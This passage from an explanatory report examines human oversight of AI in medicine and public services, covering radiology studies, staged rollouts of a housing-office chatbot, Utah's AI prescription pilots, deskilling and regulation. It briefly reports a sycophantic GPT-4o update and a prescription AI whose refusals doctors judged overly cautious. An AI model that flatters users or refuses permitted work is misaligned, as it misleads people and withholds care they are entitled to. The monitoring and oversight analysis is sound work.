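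### When the model beats the person using it

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues drew a radical conclusion from similar results in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They had professional radiologists (227, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*) assess chest X-rays with and without each of two aids, an AI's estimates and the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. On average, its estimates did not make them more accurate, but the clinical history did.

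Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both estimates came from the same image. A harmless shadow that looks like a tumour can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both together.

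In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The specialists who checked the Thai model's work caught fewer dangerous cases than the model did. Where there are few specialists, requiring a person for every case also makes patients wait weeks for a result that a model could give them at once.

One reason to keep a person involved is that average accuracy barely reflects errors on rare conditions. If one scan in 10,000 shows an unusual disease and the model always misses it, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, so a rule based on average accuracy will send those patients to the model. A person may also know something useful that isn't in the image, such as the clinical history, which helped in Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment.

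Some of the mistakes may be specific to experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* studied radiologists who used AI on real patients with possible blood clots in the lung. It found that they actively judged the AI's suggestions instead of simply accepting or rejecting them, and that their pattern of agreement changed over time. This is a reason for a hospital to measure what its own staff do before taking cases away from them, though it doesn't prove that the radiologists' decisions were better. Radiologists who no longer read routine scans may also lose skill.

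Accountability is a weaker argument for human sign-off than it seems. A patient whose cancer is missed deserves an explanation from someone, but if a radiologist approves hundreds of results a day at a glance, the signature gives the patient someone to blame and very little protection. The hospital and the company can take responsibility for the cases their model decides if the law or a contract requires it.

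Patients' wishes carry more weight. Retinal Physician cites surveys in England and in poorer settings in which patients and practitioners supported AI screening as long as people oversaw it. Beede found that Thai patients did not much mind whether a person or an AI read their pictures and cared more about the visit itself. The two findings are compatible, since the Thai patients were under medical supervision throughout. Specialists could also provide oversight without reading every scan, by checking samples, investigating errors and seeing any patient who asks.

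Present evidence supports dividing the work between models and people more strongly than it supports removing people. In MASAI, the largest trial discussed here, a model replaced one of two readers. A clinic that wants to let a model clear scans alone should first run it alongside its radiologists without showing them its output, as Penda did with its clinical officers, and count the serious cases the model would have cleared. The case for letting a model work alone is strongest where scans would otherwise go unread or be read too late.

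The housing office faces the same choice if it extends its chatbot from advice to rulings. The model could approve applications in which every payslip is below the limit and the household members are easy to count. Applications with irregular wages should go to an officer, because the payslips alone may not settle the case. Every refusal should also go to an officer, since a tenant who has lost $3,600 needs to reach someone who can hear about facts missing from the papers and has the authority to change the ruling.

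## Releasing the system in stages and watching its effects

Even a good user trial leaves gaps in what the housing office knows about the system. A trial with 1,000 tenants may include nobody who lives on tips or has just left prison, and it tests a version of the model that the supplier may replace within months. The office can learn more from real use if early mistakes reach few people and somebody is looking for them, so it should widen access in steps.

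### From silent running to wider use

In the first stage, silent running, the chatbot drafts an answer to each real enquiry, and only the officers see it. A wrong draft harms no one, but this stage can't show how tenants react to the answers. The later stages let tenants see them, with less checking as the evidence grows. The office might write down a plan like this one:

| Stage | Who sees the answers | Move on if | Go back or stop if |
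|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Officers, beside their own replies | 300 answers contain no serious error | Any answer contains a serious error |
| Full review | 300 tenants, once an officer has approved each answer | Officers correct few answers, none of them for a serious error | Officers can't keep up with the checking |
| Sampled review | A random half of tenants; officers check 50 answers a week afterwards | Eligible tenants with the chatbot apply more often than those without it | The checks find two serious errors within four weeks |
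| Wider use | All tenants, with the same weekly check | | The same, or the supplier changes the model without notice |

The office can calculate in advance how often a stopping rule will stop the chatbot. Officers check 200 answers in four weeks and stop the chatbot if they find at least two with a serious error. If 2% of all answers contain a serious error, they will stop it about 91% of the time. If the rate is 0.1%, they will stop it needlessly about 2% of the time.

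The plan should set these conditions before the launch because they are hard to agree on later. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease because users seemed to like the update. The plan should also name a person who can switch the chatbot off without anyone's permission, and provide for enough helpline staff to take over the same day.

Switching the chatbot off doesn't help tenants who have already followed its bad advice. If the chatbot told 40 eligible people not to apply, the office has to find and write to them, so it needs a record of what the chatbot told each tenant and, with their consent, a way to reach them.

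### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system chooses from a list of approved treatments based on photographs and medical details. It offers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and does not treat severe acne.

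ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third stage, doctors review a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

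A serious error here is a cream that could harm the patient, for instance because she is pregnant. The table shows the chance that doctors would see at least one such error in each stage, assuming they recognise every error they look at. The size of the weekly sample is a guess.

| True rate of serious errors | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | One week's sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99% | 46% |
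| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 63% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% |

A first stage without a serious error would therefore rule out only error rates above about 3%. A second stage without one would rule out rates above 0.6%, or 0.75% if the 500 include the first 100. That may be enough evidence for acne creams, but far too little for a drug that can kill.

The weekly sample is best at revealing a sudden breakdown. If the error rate rose to 1%, a check of 20 prescriptions a week would take about five and a half weeks, on average, to find the first error. At 500 prescriptions a week, about 27 patients would have received a harmful prescription by then.

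These figures overstate how well the review detects errors, because doctors overlook some. If they notice only half, a first stage with no reported errors rules out only error rates above 6%. Doctors also judge each prescription from what the app collected, so they can't see anything it failed to ask about. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, but 100 patients might sign up within days, so the first stage could end before anyone knows whether any patient's skin has improved. Each stage should therefore have a minimum length as well as a minimum number of patients.

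Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how such figures can change. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic's data from before the launch showed a match with doctors in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They agreed with 69% of its refusals and found the others overly cautious. Overall, they agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases. The 99% and 85% figures may not measure the same thing, but a builder should not expect a score from before the launch to hold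 afterwards.

Doctronic also reports that in 97% of cases at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate, after a second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first did not approve. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because renewals that the first doctor approved got no second review. A fairer check would also send a random sample of those to a second doctor. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Utah has since begun an independent review, and it launched its newer pilots with outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

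Fortune (2026) reported in January that Doctronic's plan required doctors to review the first 250 prescription renewals in each category of medication before the AI could act alone. That is enough to rule out serious error rates above about 1.2% in each category. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor still approved every renewal. It promised that the AI would have to show "consistent safety" before the next phase, but gave no figure for this.

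Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the pilot was still in its first phase in November. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis. Utah can still choose a figure for its own pilots by weighing the harm of each error against the harm of going without treatment, as the housing office did with its figures of $120 and $3,600.

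### What to watch after release

Complaints reveal little about the worst errors, because a tenant whom the chatbot wrongly discourages from applying may never find out. The office has to look for these tenants. For example, each month it could request payslips from 50 tenants the chatbot discouraged and have an officer rule on their cases.

It can also measure the system's effects by giving access first to a randomly chosen half of the tenants and using the other half as a comparison group until their turn comes. If applications rose in both groups before then, that would suggest a cause other than the system, such as a rent increase.

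Results can also change when the users change. The eye-screening model in India rejected pictures from patients over 60 more than twice as often as pictures from younger patients. If the share of older patients rose from 30% to 50%, the overall rejection rate would rise from about 20% to 24% with the same model. A clinic should therefore track who its patients are and which cameras it uses, as well as the model's results. For the housing office, a jump in questions about redundancy pay may be the first sign that a large employer has closed and that the office's test questions are out of date.

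Model updates need a new test even when the supplier calls them improvements. The office should stay on a fixed version if the supplier allows it, and run the same test questions every week in case the model changes anyway. Changing a threshold also counts as an update. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many refusals too cautious. That might well help patients, but the first five months of reviews would then cover a stricter system than the one in use. Nolla can't make such changes alone, because under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company, all parties must sign any change to the approved plan.

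Random checks can take a long time to reveal problems that affect only a small group. If 3% of tenants are Somali speakers, a weekly sample of 50 answers includes one or two of theirs, and collecting 100 would take more than a year. The office should therefore check extra answers for such groups, as it did in its tests before the launch.

The officers who review the chatbot's answers need checking too. Suppose they correct 4% of its answers in the first month and 0.5% in the sixth. The chatbot may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading. The office can find out by planting errors in the answers they review, before any tenant sees them, and counting how many they catch. It can also measure how long they spend on each answer. If an officer takes ten seconds over a case that needs five minutes, her approval is no evidence that the answer is right. The office could then show each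 officer how she compares with her colleagues, as Penda Health's clinics did.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

Some effects take months to appear, and may show up only when the system is off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark these growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

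Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less focused without them.

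In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the software was on. A hospital that compared only days with and without AI in those months would have concluded that the software raised detection by three percentage points, although doctors had found adenomas at least as often before they had the software. Randomised trials of such software could exaggerate its benefit in the same way. An organisation should therefore measure how well its staff do before it introduces a system.

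The study did not assign the doctors or the two periods at random, and other things changed between the periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

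The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into over and under 60. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these are the kind most likely to become cancer. In a reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

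A Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
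| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. The trial found no clear loss of skill and no lasting gain, but some of the less experienced doctors did so few examinations in the last phase that the trial could have missed a modest change.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. In that case, the doctors would have formed a habit of waiting for the software's marks rather than lost their ability. The habit would still harm a patient examined on a day the software failed. There is little evidence either way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of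 lost skill only in the Polish study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better work later, though they studied only six.

Hospitals can take precautions without waiting for an answer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, argues that some loss of practice is harmless if staff put their attention to better use, as with calculators. It recommends measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. The housing office could ask its officers to decide a few cases a month without the model and compare their accuracy with a record from before the launch.

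### Harms that build up over many conversations

Users, like staff, can change in ways that checking answers one at a time will not reveal. Ibrahim and colleagues call these interaction harms. Suppose a tenant gets 30 correct answers from the chatbot in a year and stops ringing her adviser, who would have noticed that she also qualifies for help with heating.

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to detect such harm. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and to socialise less. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. A trial would have to assign the amount of use at random to test whether heavier use causes these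 problems.

The housing office can do something similar on a small scale, because it gave half its tenants access first. After six months, it could ask both groups which other benefits they receive and when they last spoke to an adviser. If the tenants with the chatbot receive fewer of these benefits, the office has found a harm that its weekly checks would have missed, and it could have the chatbot mention the adviser.

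### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, which include many kinds of medical software and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. These duties would probably apply to a housing office in Europe that let a model approve applications, but it is less clear whether they would apply to a chatbot that only advises tenants.

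Under the Act, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions explicitly. Awareness is a weak protection, since Skitka's students followed false prompts even after being told to verify them. The Act also imposes stronger duties. The organisation using the system must monitor it, report serious incidents and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act. The developer must keep collecting evidence of how the system performs for as long as it is in use.

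Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the member states then backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. It lets a company submit a plan for future updates and the tests each update must pass, so that the company doesn't have to apply again for every change. In 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of such devices in real use, including how to detect a decline. It has been slower to decide what companies must do about the results. The FDA's role in Utah is also unclear. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a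 state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

The US standards institute, NIST, offers voluntary guidance. Developers can also choose to take part in its ARIA programme, which tests AI applications. Testers check what the model can do, try to make it misbehave, and run field tests in which people use it as they normally would. The field tests are the most similar to the user trials described earlier.

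Utah is preparing stricter rules for AI in medicine. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft law of 24 November defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician judging a particular output for a particular patient before the patient receives it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time would not count. By this definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. The later stages could go ahead only under a temporary agreement with the state, and whoever controlled the system could face a malpractice claim as a doctor would. The definition is also useful outside Utah, because an organisation that adopted it could not describe checking a weekly sample as human oversight of every decision.

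Liability can also make staff rely on AI too much. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When no AI was used, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow every flag. But only 48.8% sided with the patient after learning that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so a hospital protects its doctors by knowing and publishing how often its AI's flags are wrong.

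### Whether user trials should be compulsory

None of these rules requires a developer to show, in a trial with users, that people do better with the system than without it. The argument for requiring such trials is that people using a model can do worse than the model does alone, as the medical trial by Bean and colleagues found. Companies have little reason to test for this gap, since a bad result hurts sales and competitors may not have tested for it. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage by making competitors run trials too, and the same trial suggests that the cost need not be prohibitive.

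Opponents can point out that models change faster than trials finish. A general chatbot also has thousands of uses, too many to test. Some effects are too small or rare for any affordable trial to detect, as with treatment failures at Penda's clinics. Delaying a model's release also does harm, especially where people would otherwise wait a long time for care or get none. And a company that has to run a trial can make it easy to pass, for example by comparing its product with a worse chatbot instead of with what people use now.

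These objections weigh against requiring a full trial before every release, but they are much weaker against requiring trials only for particular uses. A regulator could require a trial for systems that companies sell for high-stakes decisions, such as medical triage or eligibility for benefits, and another after any change that alters the systems' advice. It could choose the outcome to measure and the comparison group itself, and require the company to publish the result. Where delay would be harmful, it could let the company release the system in stages, with the first users chosen at random, so that the release serves as the trial.

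Such a rule would still not cover the case of the woman with the sore calf, who asked a general chatbot that was not sold to her as a medical device. Chatbot companies can see from their logs which serious questions people ask most. Regulators could require trials on those questions, but they would have to decide how many uses to cover and how often to repeat the tests, with little experience to guide them.
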